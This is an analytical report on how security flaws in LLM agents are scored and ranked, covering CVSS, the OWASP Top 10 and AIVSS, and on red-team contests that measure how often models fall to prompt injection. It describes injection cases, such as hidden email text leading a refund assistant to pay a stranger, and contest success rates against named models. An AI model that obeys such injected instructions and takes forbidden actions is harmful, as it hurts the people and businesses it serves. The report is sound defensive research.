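A standard scoring method may help if the retailer's two colleagues come back with different answers, but it won't necessarily settle the disagreement. Security teams have several methods to choose from. In each, an assessor answers fixed questions about a flaw, and a formula, grid or decision tree turns the answers into a rating that other teams can understand. Most of these methods are older than today's language models, so their questions may not suit them. Two people may also answer the same questions differently.

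### Four ways to rate a flaw

| Method | What the assessor supplies | How the method combines it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 11 multiple-choice answers | Looks up the combination in an expert ranking | 0 to 10, in bands from None to Critical |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 15 marks from 1 to 10 | Averages likelihood and impact separately, then reads the rating from a grid | Note, Low, Medium, High or Critical |
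| DREAD | 5 marks from 1 to 10 | Averages them | Low, Medium or High |
| SSVC | 4 or 5 multiple-choice answers | Follows a decision tree | Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-cycle or Immediate |

CVSS is the industry standard for scoring severity. Five of the questions in version 4.0 concern how hard the attack is, such as whether it works over the internet and whether it requires a login. The other six concern harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in the systems connected to it. OWASP considers the questions about connected systems particularly important for agents, because a compromise in one agent often spreads to others. Scores from 4.0 count as Medium, from 7.0 as High and from 9.0 as Critical.

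Earlier versions of CVSS used a formula. In version 3.1, if a flaw affects only one component, the score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

ease of attack = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

harm = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

The letters stand for numbers attached to the assessor's answers on attack route, complexity, privileges, user interaction, confidentiality, integrity and availability. A stranger can email the refund assistant without a login or anyone's help, so the ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The severity band then depends on how the assessor rates the harm to integrity from a bad $200 refund. A rating of "low" (0.22) gives a harm value of 1.41 and a score of 5.3, which is Medium, while "high" (0.56) gives a score of 7.5, which is High.

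*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier complaint that the CVSS formula has no empirical or theoretical justification. Version 4.0 drops the formula. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and had experts rank them. A calculator finds the right group and adjusts the score for the flaw's position within it. FIRST stresses that CVSS measures severity and that organisations should not use it to measure risk. The base score leaves out how often attacks occur and how much money is at stake.

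The OWASP Risk Rating tries to include both likelihood and impact. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) describes a version in which the assessor scores eight factors for likelihood, such as the attacker's motivation and the chance of detection, and seven for technical and business impact. An average below 3 is low, and an average of 6 or more is high.

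Suppose the retailer's likelihood marks for a fraudulent refund average 7. The technical marks are 2, 5 and 1, which average 2.67, and the business marks are 3, 3, 2 and 2, which average 2.5. The impact is the average of those two figures, about 2.6, and high likelihood with low impact is rated Medium on the grid. For a leak of customer records with the same likelihood, the technical marks might be 8, 1 and 1 and the business marks 6, 7, 8 and 8. The impact is then 5.3 and the rating is High. The ratings put the two flaws in a sensible order, but the leak's impact counts only as medium because it doesn't affect integrity or availability, and the low marks for those pull the average down.

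Averaging causes more trouble in DREAD, which Microsoft developed to score damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The fraudulent refund might score 3, 8, 8, 2 and 8, and the leak 8, 5, 5, 6 and 5. Both average 5.8, although the leak does far more damage. Researchers still use DREAD. In *Securing educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2026) applied it to 50 attacks on language models in education and rated four critical, including direct prompt injection and multi-step jailbreaks.

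SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) produces a deadline instead of a number. It has separate decision trees for suppliers, who write a fix, and deployers, who install it. A supplier considers whether anyone has exploited the flaw, how useful it is to an attacker, how much control it gives, and whether it endangers the public. For example, a flaw that has a published demonstration and that attackers can exploit automatically is rated Immediate if it gives total control of a system holding concentrated, valuable data and could significantly harm the public. It is rated Scheduled if the control is partial, the value is spread thinly, and the public danger is minimal. The retailer supplies its assistant's code and deploys someone else's model, so it may need both trees.

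### Fifty-six attacks, with language models as raters

In December 2024, Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether these methods can tell attacks on language models apart. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types: two kinds of jailbreak, prompt injection, evasion, copying a model through queries, working out what data a model was trained on, and poisoning. They scored each attack with all four methods, using version 3.1 of CVSS.

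Many of the ratings hardly varied across the 56 attacks. The CVSS attack route was "network" for 55 of them. In SSVC, 53 had a working demonstration but no known active use. DREAD damage scores were mostly 7, 8 or 9. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing methods are inadequate for attacks on language models and that the field needs new ones.

That conclusion goes further than the results support. If 55 attacks arrive over a network, "network" is the right answer for all of them, but the question doesn't help rank them. The total scores also varied more than many of the individual answers. The eight prompt injections received CVSS scores from 5.9 to 9.3, which covers Medium, High and Critical.

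The choice of raters may explain some of the similarity between scores. Three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, answered the questions. The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged their answers, which pulls an unusual score towards the others. The models also tended to repeat themselves. GPT-4o gave two different jailbreaks identical scores, then changed several when the researchers asked for distinct evaluations. It also took "discoverability" to mean how well researchers in general understood an attack, and lowered its score from 8 to 5 after the term was explained. Some of the variation in the results therefore depends on when the researchers stepped in.

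Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine known software flaws that already had official ratings. The models reproduced every CVSS answer for seven of the nine flaws, but every SSVC answer for only one. The CVSS ratings may well have been in the models' training data, since they had been public for years. Some of the paper's scores are also wrong. For two jailbreaks, the paper reports 7.2, but its own answers produce 5.8 under the CVSS 3.1 formula.

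Using several models does little to correct such errors. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had five families of models rate more than 31,000 published flaws. The models tended to get the same flaws wrong, and combining their answers improved accuracy only marginally.

*SkillVetBench* (2026) provides better evidence that CVSS misses something. It examines malicious "skills", packages that people add to an agent to extend its abilities. Skills that contained prompt injections had a mean CVSS 4.0 score of only 3.57, and those that exposed data averaged 1.84, both in the Low band. According to the paper, the danger lies in what the instructions get an agent to do when it runs, which a static score doesn't capture. Its remedy is to have a language model judge each skill, so it too depends on a model as rater.

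### Do people agree?

People also disagree about the severity of flaws in conventional software. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) describes a flaw that scores 8.8 in the US National Vulnerability Database and 5.5 in a commercial one. In a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi that Wunder and colleagues summarise, 38% of evaluations put a flaw in a different severity band from the national database.

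Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of flaw with version 3.1. The users disagreed about basic matters, such as whether an attack needs a user's help, even for some of the most widespread flaws. The wording of the questions explained more of this disagreement than the users' experience and knowledge of the manual did. Nine months later, 59 of the users rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings.

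The 68% counts people who changed at least one rating, and each person rated several flaws, so the share of ratings that changed can be much lower. If each person rated four flaws and every rating had an independent one-in-four chance of changing band, about 68% of people would change at least one (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68). Even if only one rating in four changes when the same person repeats it, some of the differences between two flaws' scores will be noise.

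### A score built for agents

OWASP has developed a method for agents, the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It released the latest version, 0.8, on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The idea is that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw worse. A database flaw in a reporting tool is bad, but the same flaw in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor is worse. AIVSS therefore starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and fills part of the gap between it and 10:

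AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × ThM] × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier (ThM) is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, which OWASP sets almost as high as the value for active attacks because many attacks on agents consist of ordinary language, which anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The assessor scores ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the factor sum is the total of these scores.

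Suppose the retailer's developer and its security lead both score the refund assistant. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume a CVSS score of 5.0.

| Factor | What it measures | Developer | Security lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether the agent acts without human approval | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | How broad and powerful its tools are | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language | Whether ordinary language drives its actions | 1 | 1 |
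| Context | How much surrounding information shapes its decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | How much its behaviour varies for the same input | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | How hard it is to trace why it acted | 0.5 | 1 |
| Persistence | How long it keeps memory | 0 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Whether it can take on different roles | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | How much it works with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Whether it can change its own prompts, tools or code | 0 | 0 |
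| Sum | | 3.5 | 5.5 |

They disagree by half a step on four factors, and both can defend their choices. OWASP's scoring guide gives half a point for autonomy in "non-critical" tasks and a full point for autonomy in production. The developer thinks small refunds are non-critical, while the security lead points out that the assistant is in production. They also differ on whether a $200 limit is a strict guardrail, whether a log of payments explains the model's choices, and whether an email thread is a kind of memory. With a ThM of 0.97 and no mitigation, the scores are:

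developer: 5 + 5 × 0.35 × 0.97 = 6.7 (Medium)

security lead: 5 + 5 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 7.7 (High)

Two of the four disagreements would have been enough to change the severity band, since a factor sum of 4.5 gives a score of 7.2. The effect shrinks as the CVSS score rises, because less room remains below the maximum of 10. At a CVSS score of 9.0, the same disagreement moves the result only from 9.3 to 9.5, and both are Critical.

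Mitigation can affect the score more than all ten factors. The part of the formula in brackets cannot exceed 10, so a flaw with "strong" mitigation scores at most 6.7, which is Medium. In one of OWASP's examples, false data leads an agent to shut off a city's water supply. The score is 9.2 (Critical) without mitigation and would be 6.1 (Medium) with strong mitigation. That drop might be fair if the defences are strong, but it depends on a single judgement about them.

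OWASP chose 0.67 because it believes no defence removes all of an agent's risk, and it calls the figure provisional until organisations report how well their defences work. A fixed discount also works poorly for small systems. A daily ceiling might cut the retailer's expected loss by 99% and another strong defence might cut it by half, but both would get the same 0.67.

### How well AIVSS separates flaws

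OWASP works through ten examples, one for each of its main categories of agent risk. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and span all four bands from Low to Critical. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. High scores are unsurprising because the examples illustrate serious risks and assume no mitigation. But the formula can only raise a score before mitigation is counted, and it raises low scores the most. A team that uses it on capable agents may therefore find that nearly everything is urgent. Mansour Bahar and Wazan made a similar complaint about the older methods.

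The results can be odd. In the lowest-scoring example, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. OWASP gives the assistant 0 for tools and describes the impact as low, yet the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. The refund assistant can pay out money, but by the developer's count it scores less than 7.1.

Human raters can still agree on AIVSS bands under good conditions. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. Eight people from universities and companies answered the CVSS questions and scored the ten factors for 25 threats to the protocol, and the researchers calculated the bands from their answers. Two raters' answers put a threat in the same band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80.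 Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true level of agreement could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

These raters practised on two examples first, and the researchers specified the system design for each threat. A retailer's staff would have neither advantage. Agreement on bands can also hide disagreement on the factors, since two people may score several factors differently and still get the same band.

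Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum and then applies the multipliers. One of their threats, the reuse of a signed payment authorisation, has a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4.0. It scores 6.3 (Medium) under version 0.5 and 9.3 (Critical) under the version 0.8 formula with the same factor sum. One of the ten factors differs between the versions, but under version 0.8 the threat would score 8.9 even with a factor sum of zero. A company's ratings could therefore jump when it adopted the new version, even if its systems had not changed.

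### Adding up ranks

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank flaws, but the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning. A 10 is not twice as bad as a 5, and the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells teams to ignore differences within a band and not to average scores across flaws.

This is good advice, but the formula doesn't follow it. The levels 0, 0.5 and 1 are also ordinal. They only rank long-term memory above session memory and session memory above none, but adding them assumes that the two steps are equal and that a step in memory matters as much as a step in autonomy.

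The assumption can change which system is rated worse. Suppose one agent has five factors at the middle level and another has two at the top level, with all other factors at zero. If the middle level is worth 0.5, their sums are 2.5 and 2.0, so the first agent scores higher. If it is worth 0.3, the sums are 1.5 and 2.0, and the order reverses. The definitions of the levels don't justify choosing 0.5 over 0.3.

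OWASP also tells teams to act on a difference between two scores when they fall in different bands, such as 6.8 and 7.2. But the refund assistant's score falls on either side of that boundary depending on who fills in the form. SSVC uses a decision tree instead of arithmetic, and OWASP is developing an SSVC method for agents to go with AIVSS. Assessors would still have to agree on the answers, because one different answer can change the deadline.

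### What rough scores are good for

In a survey of CVSS users by Wunder and colleagues, 85% of participants considered the system inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. An assessment takes about five minutes on average, and a team with more flaws than it has time to fix needs some way to decide where to start.

A rough ranking can be much better than none. Suppose a scan of the retailer's systems finds 200 flaws, of which 20 are dangerous, and staff can fix 40 this month. If they choose at random, they will fix about four of the dangerous ones. If they fix the 40 with the highest scores, and those include only 60% of the dangerous flaws, they will fix 12. The other eight dangerous flaws rank below the top 40, so a low score does not prove that a flaw is safe.

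This defence works only if the score tracks the kind of danger the team cares about. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS, which scores severity, with EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and found that their bands agreed no more often than chance would produce. Both could be right, since they measure different things, but a team that sorts by CVSS alone may not fix the flaws that attackers are most likely to use.

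For a single system such as the refund assistant, the answers behind the score are more useful than the score. OWASP advises restricting the agent before working on the underlying flaw if the agent's features account for most of a high score. The retailer could also calculate the score from both sets of answers and report the range, 6.7 to 7.7, with the four factors that cause it. The developer and the security lead can settle at least one of those factors by trying to work out from the log why the assistant paid last week's strangest refund.

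## Do expert rankings match recorded incidents?

A team can only score the flaws it finds, so it has to decide which kinds to look for first. A popular guide is OWASP's ranked list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) published the third edition in early August and counted more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours.

Earlier editions of OWASP's ranking were based only on practitioners' judgement. For this edition, OWASP also compared that judgement with recorded incidents. The two differ most on misinformation and on prompt injection, the risk that practitioners rank first.

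### How OWASP made the list

An article by ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes a project that gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The project built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and found that 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to sort. Hundreds of practitioners also voted on which risks matter most.

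The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they did not want a single noisy year of data to override the practitioners.

| Risk | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that makes a model depart from its deployer's instructions | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets or credentials | 2 | 2 |
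| Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than a task needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Tampered or untrustworthy models, datasets and packages | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Planted material in what a model learns from or searches | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests that use up computing time or money | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | False output that people or programs act on | 9 | 7 |
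| Hidden context exposure | Leaks of prompts, tool descriptions and similar material | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the index that a system searches | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Software that acts on output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

ReversingLabs' account does not make clear whether misinformation or unbounded consumption ranks sixth, but SC Media, which produced its summary in partnership with OWASP, ranks unbounded consumption ahead of misinformation.

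A risk can fall in the ranking without becoming smaller. Improper output handling fell to last place even though OWASP widened the category to include programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output, the method EchoLeak used to extract data. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the category fell only because everything above it became more urgent.

The effect of giving incident data a one-quarter weight depends on whether the weights apply to ranks or to scores. Suppose a risk comes first in the vote and eleventh in the incident data. If the weights apply to ranks, it gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, which places it below a risk that came second in both and gets 2.0. If the weights apply to scores out of 100, a risk with 100 in the vote and 20 in the data gets 80, which still places it above a risk with 75 in both. Prompt injection's first place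 is therefore easier to explain if OWASP weighted scores and prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin.

### What counts as an incident

Incident databases also count events in which nobody suffered a loss. The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is about the size of OWASP's collection and draws on similar sources, though it may not be the same material. It includes real attacks, published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and red-team findings. It also has an entry for each test in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. A count of such entries partly measures what researchers chose to study.

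The release announcement for *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* gives a total of 7,725 entries, each labeled "curated", "reviewed" or "auto" so that users can exclude those with less vetting. The dataset's compilers merge entries that seem to describe the same event and keep the highest severity rating when the sources disagree.

Databases of harm have a different bias. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from the public and from experts. MIT, which uses a language model to classify the database's reports, warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. People are more likely to submit a strange or newsworthy failure than a common one, such as a wrong answer about a parcel. MIT's classifier agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is reassuring only to the extent that experts agree, and people who rate software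 flaws often disagree.

### Where the vote and the incidents agree

Sensitive information disclosure is near the top of both the practitioners' ranking and the incident data. The two also agree on excessive agency, which was one of the two risks that climbed the most on the list. Michael Bargury of Zenity calls excessive agency the clearest case of agreement. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's commentary, says much the same about both risks.

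This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because practitioners read about the same public incidents that the databases record. If a widely reported theft influenced both the vote and the data, OWASP has partly counted the same evidence twice.

Excessive agency may also have climbed the OWASP list because there are more agents. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP first drew up the list, but that agents had become normal by 2026. If the number of agents triples while incidents double, incidents per agent fall by a third, but nobody can detect that fall without counting agents as well as incidents.

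OWASP's leaders say they now have evidence for their main advice, which is to build systems so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. The incident data suggests that agents with broad permissions cause a good deal of damage. Researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without tighter permissions to show that these would have prevented the damage.

### Why prompt injection is so low in the records

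Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten if risks were ranked by raw incident counts. Even so, if each record has one label, injection could account for up to one-eleventh of the 6,639 records, or about 600, because at least ten other categories have at least as many. OWASP also left 1,075 records unsorted, which could include injections that were hard to recognise from vague reports.

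OWASP attributes the low count to strong defences: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This explanation has some merit, because recent models resist many attacks that worked on older ones, and a company that blocks an attack has little reason to publish it.

But statements by two experts are hard to reconcile with this explanation. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called injection an "unresolved problem". Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could still be right about models if companies limit the damage by other means, such as restricting permissions.

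Most of the firms in the British government's survey that used or were considering AI had no security practices for it. If defences were keeping the number of recorded incidents low, these firms should be having many incidents. Invicti also says that systems are mostly undefended against instructions hidden in images, audio and video, so those attacks should be appearing in the records too.

Defensive work also creates records, because vulnerability databases list flaws that researchers report, whether or not a criminal ever uses them. EchoLeak qualifies for an entry even though Microsoft found no victims. Searching harder for injection flaws should therefore produce more entries, whereas OWASP's explanation predicts fewer.

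Another possibility is that practitioners overrate the attack. Demonstrations of it are memorable, and some of the people warning about it sell protection. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that Wilson is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. Still, a high vote and a low count can both be correct. Patel notes that the vote reflects what worries practitioners, and people can reasonably worry about a serious attack before it becomes common.

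Victims may also fail to notice an attack. If hidden text in an email leads the refund assistant to pay a stranger $200, the payment looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. Staff who never inspect the email's raw text will log it as a mistake, if they log it at all. A retailer that discovers the cause may still prefer not to tell its customers.

Finally, the databases may contain prompt injections recorded under other categories. EchoLeak began with an injected email (prompt injection), used an automatically loaded image (improper output handling) and could have exposed internal documents (sensitive information disclosure). *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a blog post in Chinese, describes an OWASP diagram that sorts the ten risks into ways into a system, amplifiers and final impacts. A single attack can involve all three, so a classifier that allows one label per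 record has to choose among them. A company reporting a leak may also know only that data got out.

Mislabelling probably explains a good part of the gap between expert rankings and recorded incidents. It would happen even if defenders, attackers and victims all behaved exactly as OWASP expects, and it would also help explain why disclosure ranks so high. Estimating how much of the gap it explains would require going back to the records.

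### Why misinformation is so high

Misinformation shows the reverse pattern. Invicti reports that practitioners ranked it near the bottom while it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. It rose only two places because the practitioner vote counts three times as much as the incident data.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary from another security company, suggests that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, while many recorded failures involve none. This fits what the blogger Eric wrote down before opening the list. Eric's three most important risks to LLM applications were injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much, and did not include misinformation. One blogger is weak evidence, but security specialists spend their careers on adversaries, and this probably affects how they vote.

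False output also does more harm than it used to, because other software now acts on it. In Invicti's example, a programming assistant invents a vulnerability and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. AI tools' failure to find a real flaw in Coldcard's bitcoin wallets was far more expensive.

However, the records don't support Mend.io's claim that the most expensive failures are those without an attacker, because OWASP ranked the incidents by number, and a common failure can be cheap. Suppose the refund assistant misstates a warranty in one email in 200, or 50 times a month, and attackers obtain two $200 refunds a month by injection. Misinformation is then 25 times as frequent as injection. But if only one false statement in ten costs the retailer a $40 kettle, misinformation costs 50 × 0.1 × $40, or $200 a month, while the injections cost $400.

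The misinformation category may also be too broad. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* includes deepfakes, and a harm database may hold many other cases of people using AI to deceive. If OWASP's classifiers put some of these under misinformation, the count would include events that are weak evidence about the risks of a company's own assistant. Even so, practitioners who ranked misinformation near the bottom probably underestimated how often it causes trouble.

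### Evidence from attacks in use

Known attacks with real victims would be a better check on the vote than a mixture of attacks and demonstrations, but there are few public cases. The malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace were a supply-chain attack. The Binance theft points to excessive agency, whether the thieves injected text into the company's AI tool or operated it themselves. These cases support ranking both risks highly, but the evidence for ranking prompt injection first still comes more from tests and demonstrations than from known losses.

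The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. To be listed, a flaw needs an identifying number, a clear remedy and evidence of exploitation. A faulty connector that its maker can patch fits these criteria better than a model's general tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads. Prompt injection could therefore be common in practice and still be nearly absent from the catalogue.

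Researchers could help distinguish between the explanations for injection's low count by examining the logs of a random sample of companies, including poorly defended ones, and by rereading existing incident records for injections recorded under other labels.

| Explanation | What company logs would show | What rereading the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | Many attempts, nearly all unsuccessful | Few mislabelled injections |
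| Practitioners overrate the attack | Few attempts | Few mislabelled injections |
| Victims miss or conceal it | Many attempts, some of them successful but unreported | Few mislabelled injections |
| Databases use another label | Successes that companies reported as something else | Many mislabelled injections |

The retailer could start by having staff check the raw text of 3,000 randomly chosen emails from its own mail. If they found no injections, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one email in 1,000 contains one. At 10,000 emails a month, the retailer could still be receiving almost ten emails with injections each month.

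New European rules will produce more data, but not mainly about deployments like the retailer's. Constantin reports that since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. A fuller report is due at 72 hours, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The Act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. The maker of a parcel-tracking connector has to report a bug that criminals exploit, but the Act does not require a report when they exploit a refund limit that the retailer set too high.

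## Does a more capable model make a deployment safer?

The retailer can't tell from incident records whether it would lose less money by renting a more capable model. Such a model might seem safer because people who understand more are usually harder to trick. Most of the evidence on whether this is also true of language models comes from tests in which attackers try to fool several models under the same conditions.

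### Why ability could help or hurt

Spotting a prompt injection partly depends on reading well. Suppose a customer's email about a late parcel contains a paragraph that claims to come from the shop's head office. A good reader notices that head office would not write to the shop through a customer's email, and a more capable model should notice this more often. The most capable models also tend to be the newest, so their developers have had more known attacks to train them on. The buyer benefits from this too, although it comes from training rather than ability.

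A model's greater capability can also help the attacker. A weak model may fail to carry out an injected instruction because it loses track of the order number or cannot decode disguised text. A stronger model follows complicated instructions more reliably, including an attacker's. Owners may also give more authority to a model they admire, like the manager who raises the refund limit from $200 to $2,000. Even if the new model is five times harder to fool, the expected loss from attackers who ask for the maximum then doubles.

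### The 2025 competition

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran a month-long public contest to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model was which.

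Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools, rules for the agent and a specific violation that attackers tried to cause. In one, a medical clerk's assistant had to keep each patient's records from other patients. In another, a sales agent had to respect a legal price limit on insulin. An automated judge decided whether an attack had worked, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart were available to review appeals.

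Participants, who could revise an attack and try again, made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model committed every type of violation it was tested on, so the agents' written rules were evidently a weak safeguard. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones, such as text hidden in an email, in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, which at the retailer would include an improper refund, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones.

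Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most came close to 100% with ten attempts.

Models that scored higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions used to measure capability, were somewhat harder to break on average, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness. Reasoning for longer before answering made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but hardly helped o3-mini.

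### The same question with newer models

Those models are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second Gray Swan competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 indirect attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. The organisers had developers switch off their external filters, so the results describe the models without them. Attackers could also see the conversation and knew exactly which action to obtain, unlike a stranger emailing the retailer.

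The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its correlation with GPQA scores was −0.31, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. With 13 models, this result is not statistically significant, and by the standard approximation it is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.73 and +0.29. Capability could therefore still matter a good deal on average, but in this contest it was a poor guide to any one model's security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

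The pattern was more consistent among models from one developer. Anthropic's largest model, Opus 4.5, had a lower attack success rate than the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), which had a lower rate than the small Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). Even so, the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on other models. The few attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had worked on weak models rarely succeeded on strong ones. An attacker who finds a way past the best model can therefore often use it against companies that use cheaper models.

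Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. Gray Swan is also running a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the form companies ship them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. The bounty should be more useful to buyers than another ranking of models tested on their own.

### When the attacker's model improves too

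By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks that researchers replayed from Gray Swan's contests succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind examined whether developers had solved prompt injection. They had 16 copies of a model work together on each attack, sharing notes and making up to 20 attempts each, for a maximum of 320.

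The goal was to make an agent take a harmless action unrelated to its task, such as logging a blood-pressure reading while booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions because a model may refuse a dangerous one even after it has accepted the attacker's instruction. This choice makes the test more relevant to the retailer, because a $150 refund is also an ordinary action for a refund assistant.

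The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the attackers succeeded. The Gemini models ran without safety classifiers or other defences outside the model, and the three Chinese models ran on hosted services.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
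| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Among the Gemini models, the most capable was by far the hardest to fool. But GLM-5.3 was far easier to fool than Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though it scored higher on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill (54.4% against 22.3%). The comparison among Gemini models is more reliable than the comparison between developers, because Google was testing its own models and the attackers began with strategies developed against an older Gemini.

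An assistant that runs on an old model, like the retailer's, also becomes easier to fool over time even if nobody changes it, because attackers can rent newer models. This is probably the strongest reason to upgrade. The failure rate of the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rose from 27% in the first column of results to 66% in the second, where a better model attacked it.

### What developers report about their own models

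Developers publish test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reported in February 2026, shows that one model's results can vary widely between settings. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A supplier that quoted only the 0% result would be accurate but could mislead a customer whose agent will work through a screen.

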